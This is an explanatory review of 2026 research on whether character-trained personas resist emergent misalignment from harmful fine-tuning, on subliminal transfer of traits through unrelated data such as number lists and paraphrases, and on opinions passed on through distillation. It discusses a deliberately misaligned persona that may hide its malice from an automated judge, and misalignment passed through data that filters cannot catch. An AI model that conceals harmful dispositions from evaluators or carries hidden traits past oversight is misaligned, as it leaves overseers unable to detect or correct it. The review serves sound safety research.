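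In *Context Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, Giuseppe Birardi and his collaborators took the eleven Qwen 2.5 7B personas that Maiya's team had released and tried to corrupt them by fine-tuning each on harmful data. Every persona, even the humorous and poetic ones, then gave fewer badly misaligned answers than ordinary Qwen did after the same training.

### What the experiment found

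Birardi's team used four harmful datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. It trained each persona on each dataset separately. For each run, it froze the persona's adapter and trained a second LoRA adapter, of rank 32, for one pass through the harmful data.

After fine-tuning, every model answered eight general questions 50 times each, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer from 0 ("totally misaligned") to 100, and the team counted scores of 30 or less as critically misaligned. The team left the insecure-code runs out of the main results because every model still scored above 94 after them. The other three datasets give 1,200 answers per persona.

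| Persona | Qwen, critically misaligned (%) | Qwen, average score | Llama, average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Sycophantic | 4.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| Sarcastic | 5.3 | 85.4 | 65.9 |
| Misaligned | 6.0 | 85.1 | not trained |

On Qwen, the humorous persona had the lowest rate of critically misaligned answers, at 4.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, most personas helped, some of them far more than on Qwen. The loving and goodness personas had no answers that scored 50 or less in 1,200 attempts each. But 17.2% of the sarcastic persona's answers were critically misaligned, and 31.0% scored 50 or less.

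The critical rates on Qwen are weaker evidence than "all eleven" suggests, because all eleven comparisons use the same baseline runs. If character training had no effect, ordinary Qwen would still come last among the twelve conditions one time in twelve. The misaligned persona's advantage is 12 answers in 1,200, or about one standard error. The benefit also varies by dataset. After training on risky financial advice, the mathematical persona (5.2%) and the nonchalant one (4.8%) did slightly worse than ordinary Qwen (4.5%).

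The average scores are more convincing. The eleven personas all score between 84.6 and 85.8, while ordinary Qwen scores 4.6 points below the lowest, a gap nearly four times the spread among the personas. Repeated training runs would still be useful, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, both very large.

### Why the procedure is the first suspect

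The mathematical and loving constitutions are quite different, but their adapters were trained with the same procedure and the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. If both adapters protect Qwen about equally, the procedure or the teacher is a likelier cause than the values in either constitution. Because the experiment used only one teacher, its results can't separate these two causes.

The Llama results limit this reading. The sarcastic Llama had the same constitution, teacher and procedure as the sarcastic Qwen, but the result was the opposite. Llama's goodness and sarcastic personas were also trained with the same procedure, yet the critical rate was 0% for goodness and 17.2% for sarcasm. So the choice of persona mattered a great deal in Llama. The pipeline may still give Llama some general protection, but if so, sarcasm more than cancels it.

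One commenter on the post found trouble with sarcasm unsurprising, because sarcasm is a plausible explanation for blatantly bad advice. Training on examples where an assistant recommends cryptocurrency for a child's education fund might teach a model that the assistant is malicious, or that it is joking at the user's expense. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar account, in which insecure code fits dark characters, including sarcastic ones, better than it fits a competent assistant. Sarcasm-trained Qwen had also looked malicious to EigenBench's judges without any harmful fine-tuning.

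That doesn't explain why only Llama did worse. Birardi read the lowest-scoring answers and found that Llama's were stereotyped, with sneers and openings like "Oh yes", while Qwen's were often not sarcastic and looked more like a real change of values, such as authoritarian views about gender roles. GPT-4.1 mini may therefore have taken some of Llama's irony literally. Scoring the sarcastic Llama before the harmful training would show how much of the 17.2% was already there. Birardi also suggests a new sarcasm constitution that allows irony but not contempt.

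### The inertia objection

The post's explanation is that character training teaches a model to recognise what kind of message it is dealing with, a skill the team calls context awareness. Each trait comes with varied situations, so the model has to work out how the trait applies in each. It might then treat harmful examples as facts about one task rather than a description of itself.

The team tested the idea by writing the skill directly into constitutions, with statements such as "I distinguish levels of communication." A constitution made only of such statements gave a critical rate of 7.9%, slightly worse than no persona. Combining them with the goodness traits gave 3.8%, the lowest rate in the study. Each rate comes from only about 240 answers, so 3.8% is nine answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. Both results are therefore weak evidence about whether the skill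 protects a model.

In the comments, David Africa proposed a simpler explanation, that any additional fine-tuning creates inertia against later fine-tuning. Africa said the biggest missing control was a model first trained on random or neutral data, with the same compute, number of steps and LoRA set-up. Oliver Daniels also commented, suggesting that character training hardens a persona, so that a different one takes more training steps to induce, and suspected that it does this more than an arbitrary fine-tune would.

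The team's measurements inside the models don't settle the question. The team found the direction in which ordinary Qwen's internal activity moved during harmful training, and tracked the goodness model along the same direction. The goodness model moved more slowly and levelled off at a lower value, but inertia would produce the same pattern. The comparison also favours the goodness model, because ordinary Qwen's change defined the direction. A model that changed just as much in a slightly different direction would appear to have moved less.

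If inertia only delays the change, longer harmful training should remove the advantage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports this pattern in a different setting, where reinforcement learning rewarded a model for answering disguised harmful requests. Character training slowed the change without preventing it, and the slowdown was about the same when the constitution had no rule against harm. Birardi's experiment made only one pass through the data, so it can't distinguish a delay from lasting resistance.

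### Three controls and what they would show

Birardi replied to Daniels with three possibilities: any extra fine-tuning creates inertia, the constitutional pipeline in particular creates it, or some kinds of trait training add a sensitivity to context that goes beyond a hardened persona. The team was considering three controls to distinguish between these possibilities.

The first control is a neutral constitution, which goes through the usual pipeline but contains only trivial statements, such as "I respond to questions when asked" and "I read what the user writes before responding", paired with varied everyday prompts. Unlike the control in *Persona Cartography*, it includes no instruction to stay steady. The second control is LoRA training on diverse data with no constitution. The third is training on ordinary alignment data (examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers) with similar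 compute.

After the harmful training, the explanations predict these results:

| Explanation | Neutral constitution | Diverse data | Ordinary alignment data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any extra fine-tuning creates inertia | Protects about as well as a persona | Protects about as well as a persona | Protects about as well as a persona |
| The pipeline creates inertia | Protects about as well as a persona | Protects little | Protects little |
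| Practice with traits teaches sensitivity to context | Protects less than a persona | Protects little | Protects somewhat, if the examples require judgement |

The prediction at the bottom left is the least certain. The trait "I respond to questions when asked" applies the same way everywhere, so it gives the model no practice in judging a situation. But Birardi also suspects that the variety of situations matters more than the trait, in which case the neutral constitution might protect quite well. He suggests testing this directly by keeping one trait fixed and varying only the diversity of its questions.

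The loving and goodness results on Llama suggest that good values themselves protect a model, which is not one of the three explanations. If they do, the ordinary alignment data should increase resistance and the other two controls should not.

A neutral constitution, like a blank one, would not remove the teacher's influence, because the pairs would still reflect how GLM 4.5 Air generally differs from the student, and the student would learn those differences. If the resulting adapter protected Qwen against harmful fine-tuning, the team would have to repeat the control with a second teacher before attributing the protection to the pipeline.

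### What related experiments suggest

Birardi's team does not appear to have published results from any of these controls as of December 2026, but other researchers have run similar experiments.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It trained three larger models on 2,000 harmless examples before the harmful ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. The harmless data were correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or a task of picking out the model's own summary of a news article from one by Claude. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds of data reduced average misalignment, as inertia predicts.

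On Qwen2.5-32B, however, training on correct financial or medical advice and then on risky financial advice made the model *more* misaligned than training on the risky advice alone. Later misalignment also increased on both of the open models when Tagade and colleagues assigned the labels in the summary task at random, with the same format and amount of training. Simple inertia can't explain either result, so what a model learns in the extra training evidently matters. Still, 2,000 short examples are far less than the about 14 million tokens behind each persona, and more training might produce inertia that a small amount does not.

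Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained OpenAI models with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. When they then fine-tuned one of these models on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before the reinforcement learning. That comparison is open to Africa's objection, and the researchers concede that reinforcement learning in general might be responsible. They did use a baseline with equal compute when they tested resistance to hostile prompts. The trait-trained model's average score fell by 0.12 and the baseline's by 0.25, so rewarding the traits seems to add some resistance, at least to prompts.

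*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding ordinary alignment data to pretraining gave models no meaningful resistance to harmful fine-tuning. That data came much earlier in training than a persona adapter does, so this is only weak evidence about the third control.

Anyone who runs the controls should also match the length of the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to make the model resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again. Persona training includes thousands of long self-reflections, so it could make a model seem resistant for the same reason.

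Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, subtracted a matched control-trained adapter from a constitution-trained one, and the defence against jailbreaks became stronger. If the defence had come only from what the two adapters shared, subtraction should have weakened it. They did not test harmful fine-tuning, but a neutral adapter would allow the same subtraction there.

### A saboteur that scored 98.1

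The misaligned persona's constitution includes the line "I experience a quiet pleasure in causing harm". A commenter asked how this model had scored before the harmful fine-tuning. Birardi answered that it averaged 98.1 out of 100 over 80 answers.

Either the persona did not show in the model's answers to these eight questions, or the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, missed it. The model's drop on TruthfulQA shows that the adapter had changed it. Another commenter reported that a single reply to similar questions is usually more than enough to show behavior such as gaslighting the user, which suggests that the judge missed some of it. The team says that GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the personas consistently in a preliminary check, but these models may miss the same behavior as GPT-4.1 mini.

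*Context Awareness* treats the misaligned persona's 6.0% as strong evidence that any coherent character protects a model, whatever its values. The score of 98.1 undermines that argument. A model trained to hide its malice may give fewer openly malicious answers after harmful training because it is still hiding it. The planned controls would have the same weakness if they used the same questions and judge, because a neutral adapter that made Qwen subtly worse could still score in the high nineties. A better test would include questions with checkable answers, such as medical ones, and have an expert check for advice that sounds helpful but would hurt anyone who followed it.

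## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated text

A developer can filter unwanted values out of a teacher's answers before training only if those values are visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can be passed on without being visible. A model can acquire a liking for owls from lists of numbers, as long as a copy of the same model that likes owls wrote the lists. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

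### Owls in the numbers

The experiment has five steps:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher receives a few numbers of up to three digits and continues the sequence.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

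*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), which later extended the experiment, reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

One control used a teacher with no instruction about animals, to measure how much training on numbers alone changes the answers. Another shuffled the numbers across responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. Shuffling sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so Cloud and colleagues concluded that the signal was in the sequences rather than in particular numbers. This may depend on the model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) built sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number.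 These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

The finding that matters most for persona training is that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

### What one gradient step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why a shared starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one gradient step to match those outputs moves by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

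Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If Δ was a gradient step towards naming owls, the student's step either makes naming owls more likely or leaves its probability unchanged, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its fondness for owls is *a*, and the number it writes is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *a* to 0.1, so it now writes 0.1. The student trains only on that number, which raises both of its weights equally until each is 0.05. This gives it half the teacher's fondness for owls. If the number had depended on *b* alone, the student would not have gained any fondness for owls.

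The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights have since changed only slightly, and that the student takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs directly. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be zero. The owl experiment clearly meets only the first assumption. Its student takes many steps on sampled text, and its teacher's weights have not changed, because it was instructed to love owls rather than trained to. The theorem therefore makes the result less surprising but doesn't prove it.

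Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps in a toy setting. The teacher was a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned only to copy three spare outputs of the teacher on images of pure noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, although their average cosine similarity with that direction was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs equally well.

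According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the student acquires the trait over a whole training run if the accumulated push towards it exceeds the accumulated noise. The paper adds that when the teacher and student models differ, researchers have to check separately that the student responds to the teacher's signal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. Training a student on the numbers this teacher writes then installs a similar pattern in the student. When they removed the pattern from the teacher as it wrote, nearly all the transfer disappeared. The preference did not transfer for four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, and adding their patterns to the untrained model did not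 make it name those animals either.

A constitution is also an instruction in a prompt. Activation steering reproduced Maiya's eleven personas fairly well on Llama and Gemma, so on this account a persona could transfer.

### From numbers to prose

Persona data are prose, which gives a teacher model more choices than digits do. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They discarded any paraphrase that contained words related to the animal or that a judge scored at 0.95 or lower for faithfulness. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

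Student models trained on text from a paraphraser with a preference for dolphins named dolphins 19.1 points more often than those trained on text from a neutral paraphraser. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but only 2 to 4 points for elephants, owls and wolves.

The researchers then supplied sentences that insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase these faithfully, and its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. The increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults made no significant difference, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the effect on their own. Softened insults probably don't explain it either, because a second check found softened or reversed sentiment in only 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases.

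The error bars in this experiment reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, so the gains of 2 to 4 points could easily come from variation between runs. The dolphin and eagle results are harder to explain this way because each appeared with two separate sets of sentences. However, the teacher and student were the same model throughout, while most persona pipelines use a different model as the teacher.

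### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. In their experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the context. One student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt it was trained with, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

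Even if the argument is right and the effect occurs only with LoRA, it could still occur in the open persona pipelines, because Open Character Training and *Persona Cartography* both train LoRA adapters.

Later experiments contradict the stronger claim that LoRA is *necessary*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the peak at intermediate ranks and found that it came from using the same learning rate for every rank. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full fine-tuning in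 a Pythia model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports it for teachers whose trait comes from a steering pattern instead of an instruction.

LoRA therefore seems to strengthen the effect at ordinary data sizes, but not to cause it. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how a model can change favours simple solutions, and that learning to like cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of sequences. Penalising large adapter weights had the same effect as using a low rank.

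It is uncertain how this applies to Maiya's pipeline, which used rank 64 and about 12,000 introspection transcripts. In the number experiments, models trained at rank 32 or above barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. But the transcripts average about 670 tokens, which is much longer than a list of ten numbers. The threshold also depended on the kind of teacher. When a steering pattern created the teacher's preference, 10,000 sequences transferred it about equally at every rank from 1 to 256.

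With DPO, Feng and colleagues found that raising *β* from 0.04 to 0.16 increased hidden transfer, even though the DPO formula predicts that a larger *β* keeps the ideal student closer to its starting point. This is probably because the formula assumes unlimited data. With few pairs, a small *β* lets the student fit the quirks of individual pairs, while a larger *β* limits it mainly to what the pairs have in common. The larger *β* also made the student better at ranking pairs it had not seen. At 0.64, ranking improved further but transfer fell, as expected from the formula. Maiya's team used 0.1, within the range where transfer was rising, though Feng's team used a much smaller model and pairs selected for the hidden trait.

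Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest error on held-out text. With rates chosen that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did. The headline figures therefore show that transfer can happen but overstate how much a typical run would produce.

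### Traits the teacher was not given

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, show why testing a student only for the bias a developer suspects can miss the effect. They gave each teacher one of 30 colours, cities or animals to love, trained students built on the same model on the teachers' unrelated output, such as numbers or Python code, and measured how the probability of all 30 answers changed.

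The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, or about 25%. If the gains were random, it would come first in only 1 case out of 30, or about 3%, so it came first about seven times as often as chance would produce. In the other 678 cases, some other answer gained more, usually a related one. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald".

The differences can be large. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for vermilion gave "vermilion" a log-probability 0.16 higher than a control student did, and "red" one 10.89 higher. Since these are natural logarithms, "vermilion" was only 17% more likely than in the control, while "red" was more than 50,000 times as likely, which a test for vermilion alone would have missed.

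If values transfer the way colours do, a deferential teacher might make its student more flattering or apologetic without making it clearly more deferential. Nobody has shown this for values, but the possibility is a reason to measure a group of related dispositions.

The colour experiment also shows something close to a procedure effect. The untrained model strongly favoured blue, but early in training "blue" became less likely with 29 of the 30 teachers, whatever colour the teacher favoured. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that trait probabilities shift when a model is trained on data from teachers with no preference, and that a trait's initial probability strongly predicts how unstable it is.

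### Teachers from another model family

In most persona pipelines, the teacher and student come from different developers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests this setup with text that resembles persona data. The teacher, a Qwen model trained to count letters in words, answered ordinary instructions, and students were then trained on its answers. The table shows the result alongside those of two experiments that used numbers.

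| Experiment | Student from the teacher's own model | Student from another model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Owls*: ordinary answers from a letter-counting Qwen | Counting accuracy rose by 16.8 points | Nemotron: 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control |
| Feng and colleagues: a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen | Named cats in 57% to 80% of answers | Llama: a few percent, up from none in 1,000 |
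| Tang and colleagues: numbers from small Pythia and OLMo models | In Pythia, 97% of runs beat every control, with a median gain of 35 points | Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs did, with a median gain of 2.5 points |

A shared model is therefore not necessary, but it matters a lot when the student trains on text. Its effect is less clear in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's word probabilities. When Tang and colleagues used this method with a biased teacher, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among the small Pythia models they compared most closely, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. Using a teacher from a different model family may therefore not protect a developer who uses on-policy distillation.

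Some apparent cases of hidden transfer between model families may come from meaning in the text that was too subtle for a filter to catch. In the phantom transfer experiment, Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model to admire something, such as Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions. A judge model that was given the target removed every answer it flagged as suspicious, yet the preference still passed to students from other families. Feng and colleagues searched the filtered text and found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". In their sample, a newer judge with the same instructions rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. Students trained on data filtered by the newer judge named Catholicism about half as often, so at least part of the preference was in the meaning of the text.

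### The two stages of persona training

None of these experiments used a persona pipeline, so applying them to one is inference.

In the first stage of Open Character Training, GLM 4.5 Air writes the training data for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Hidden transfer should be weak there, so most of what GLM 4.5 Air passes on should be features a person could count, such as apologies or stock phrases, or at least a faint shade of meaning, such as "reverence".

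In the introspection stage, the student trains on its own text, so writer and student share a starting point and differ only in that the writer has the constitution in its prompt. This limits what can transfer. If a model π trains on text *y* that it wrote under the same prompt, the average gradient is zero:

Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = ∇ Σ π(*y*) = 0

The second sum is the total probability of all texts, which is always 1. Apart from chance and the effects of sampling settings, the model learns only from the difference that the constitution makes. The writer also has any habit that the student picked up from GLM 4.5 Air in the first stage, so this route doesn't strengthen the habit unless the constitution brings it out further.

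If the loving constitution has the side effect of making a model more deferential, a student trained on that model's diary entries could become more deferential too, even if someone removed every deferential sentence. This could also happen when the teacher is a copy of the student, as in Dhoot and colleagues' experiments. That setup keeps out another model's habits but creates the best conditions for hidden transfer.

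A marker trait would test this. Qwen 2.5 7B is a good first student because several groups have found subliminal learning in it. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is mixed. Nief and colleagues saw no effect, while Zhao and Zhong found that related colours rose together.

| Writer | Student | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, with the constitution and a line about loving dolphins, writes introspection data | The same Qwen checkpoint | Names dolphins or related animals more often |
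| The same text | Llama | Little or no change |
| GLM 4.5 Air, with the same two instructions, writes the chosen responses | Qwen | Little or no change |
| Either writer, with the constitution alone | Both students | Sets the baseline for each comparison |

The experimenter would remove every answer that mentions animals and repeat each run with several random seeds. If the preference for dolphins rose equally in Qwen and Llama, the filter probably missed a visible cue. If it rose only in Qwen, the likely explanation would be that Qwen shares its starting weights with the model that wrote the data. A second round should replace the dolphin preference with an instruction to defer to the user, since a value may not transfer as easily as a favourite animal.

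### Attempts to block the effect

Researchers have tried to reduce this transfer by changing either the training or the text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* proposes "liminal training", which adds a penalty when the student departs from the original model's predictions. The penalty starts strong and gradually weakens. In models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the paper reports that this method greatly reduced transfer, preserved most of the intended learning, and gave more consistent results than paraphrasing the data or freezing some layers. But in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that liminal training lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The student acquired the trait later, once the penalty had weakened.

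This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, whose penalties increased transfer, but the penalties were different. Theirs mostly acted on the size of the weight changes throughout training, while liminal training acts on predictions, mainly at the start. A developer can't know whether the drift penalty in a persona recipe helps or hurts without measuring its effect.

Other methods require information that a developer may not have. Kitkana and Arora could remove the trait's component from each update because they knew the trait. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Finding them requires comparing the teacher with another that has a different trait.

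Rewriting the data is more practical. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing destroyed the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to the hidden pattern's sensitivity to small changes. The dolphin experiment is consistent with this finding because the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. A model from another family could rewrite the introspection transcripts. This would probably weaken hidden transfer, but the student would then train on the rewriting model's habits.

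### Why a filter cannot certify the text

A filter checks one answer at a time, so it can miss a bias in how often a teacher makes each of thousands of ordinary choices. Suppose a teacher's data contain 1,000 recurring choices between two equally good phrasings, and each choice comes up 10,000 times. A neutral teacher picks the first phrasing about 5,000 times, while a biased teacher that picks it 50.5% of the time does so about 5,050 times. The standard deviation of such a count is 50, so no single choice looks unusual, and no single answer contains anything objectionable.

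Someone who knew which phrasing to count in each case could add up all 1,000 excesses and get a total about 32 standard deviations above what a neutral teacher produces. A reader doesn't know which phrasings to count. The trait can still pass to a student that shares the teacher's starting point, because the student's weights already connect the phrasings to the trait.

Whether text is neutral also depends on the student model and how it is trained. A Qwen student learned to count letters from Qwen answers, but a Nemotron student learned nothing from the same answers. The same number sequences produced a strong preference for cats at one LoRA rank and almost none at another. A certificate of neutrality would therefore have to name the student and the training settings, and it would apply only to that training run.

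Filtering is still worth doing, since a better judge halved the transfer of Catholicism. Testing the teacher directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, also helps, but a clean result is not conclusive. Tang and colleagues used differently arranged documents to train teachers with about the same preference for bears, and these teachers passed on quite different amounts of it. One group had a stronger preference than another but transferred less. The more direct check is to train one student on the teacher's text and another on text from a neutral version of the same teacher, then compare how the two students behave.

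## Opinions passed on through mathematics and quiz answers

Comparing the students of two differently biased teachers can also detect opinions passed on through training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models opposite leanings on survey questions, had them answer mathematics and quiz questions, and trained smaller models on the answers. On average, the students' opinions moved slightly towards their teachers', even when student and teacher came from different model families.

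### Teachers with known leanings

Baines's team replaced GLM 4.5 Air with DeepSeek-V3.2, but swapping teachers reveals little when nobody knows how the two differ. Liu and colleagues created the difference between their teachers, so they knew what to look for in the students and in which direction.

The researchers took questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion survey questions, and kept those where the majority answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with a high school education or less (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). Half of the questions went into the training data, each in 25 rewordings, and the other half were used only for testing.

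Each training example answered a question as one of the two groups would. For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven mixtures, with the first group supplying 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the answers. They trained models on these mixtures with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and GRPO.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and each answer gets a reward *r*. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

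advantage = (*r* − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Here the reward went to answers that matched one group's majority view, and the mixture set how often each group was the target. If all eight answers give the same option, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

The five training paths were SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The stages before the last normally used the balanced mixture.

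The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with. Suppose a model gives the Democrats' majority answer to 63 of 100 questions, the Republicans' to 21 and some other answer to 16. Its score is

63 / (63 + 21) = 0.75

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often.

Training exaggerated the partisan split in the data. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, and 0.26 after SFT on data with 40%. Part of this exaggeration comes from the scoring, which counts only the option to which the model gives the highest probability. A model that learned the 60:40 split perfectly would give every Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and so score 1. When the researchers scored the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration shrank but did not disappear. On questions left out of training, the models leaned the same way but less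 strongly.

### Five thousand answers without an opinion

For each pair of groups and each training path, the researchers chose two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite leanings, making 30 teachers in total. Every teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. WinoGrande answers are 1 or 2, MMLU answers are a letter from A to D, and GSM8K answers are written solutions to school mathematics problems. None of this data included survey questions. The researchers then trained three small base models on each set of answers.

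The preference gap is the difference between the agreement scores of two students whose teachers had opposite leanings. The table gives the average gaps, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Gap on questions used to train the teachers | Gap on other survey questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

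The students acquired between 2% and 13% of their teachers' gap. The average gap was positive for every dataset, training path, pair of groups and student. It was largest for teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT and then DPO, although the researchers had matched the teachers' agreement scores across paths. A teacher's questionnaire score therefore does not determine how much of its leaning a student acquires.

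The teachers cause this gap, since the two students in each comparison differ only in which teacher answered their training questions. But every teacher leaned one way or the other, so the gap could come from a shift in one student's opinions or in both students'.

The result for Qwen is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training with three random seeds, and the agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points between runs, but they did not repeat the distillation. Suppose a student's score varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 4 points. The gap between two students' scores then has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points. Each figure for a student averages 45 such gaps, so its standard deviation would be about 0.8 points if the gaps were independent. The OLMo and Llama figures would be much larger than this variation would usually produce,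 but Qwen's 1.0 and 1.5 points would not be. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 45 comparisons share teachers and survey questions.

### What could have carried the opinions

The simplest explanation is a preference for certain option numbers. The teachers learned their opinions by answering with a number, and WinoGrande answers are also numbers. The correct WinoGrande answer is "1" for 51% of the questions, but the teachers chose "1" for between 13% and 95% of them. One pair of religion teachers, trained with SFT and then GRPO, differed by 65 percentage points.

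A habit of choosing higher- or lower-numbered answers can look like an opinion. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number. A student with no view on religion would therefore score 0.67 if it always chose the higher-numbered of the two groups' answers and 0.33 if it always chose the lower, a gap of 34 points.

The researchers found that number labels cannot fully explain the transfer, because the opinions also passed through MMLU, where the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and through the written solutions to GSM8K. However, the strongest transfer came from the religion teachers and from the path of SFT and then GRPO, which also showed the largest difference in number habits. WinoGrande may therefore have contributed a good deal to the averages.

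In another check, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the survey options, and most of the teacher models' leanings reversed too. The teachers had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers at least as much as certain opinions. Testing the students with reversed options would show whether they had learned the same preference.

Some of the signal may also have been visible in the quiz answers, because MMLU has sections on moral disputes and US foreign policy, where a teacher's leaning could affect its answer. This can't explain the transfer through school mathematics. However, the teachers solved only 41% of similar mathematics problems, and teachers with opposite leanings may have made different mistakes.

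The remaining possible explanation is the kind of hidden pattern behind subliminal learning. Subliminal learning is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting model. Only the Llama student has such a link to the teachers, because Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training it further. Yet OLMo's gap was at least as large as Llama's, so the transfer did not depend on that link. A gap of a few points in students from other families is roughly in line with the small effects that Tang and colleagues found between Pythia and OLMo models. But Blank and colleagues found no transfer from OLMo teachers to a Qwen student through number sequences. After training on a dog-loving teacher's numbers, the student named dogs in 5.2% of answers, compared with 10.1% before.

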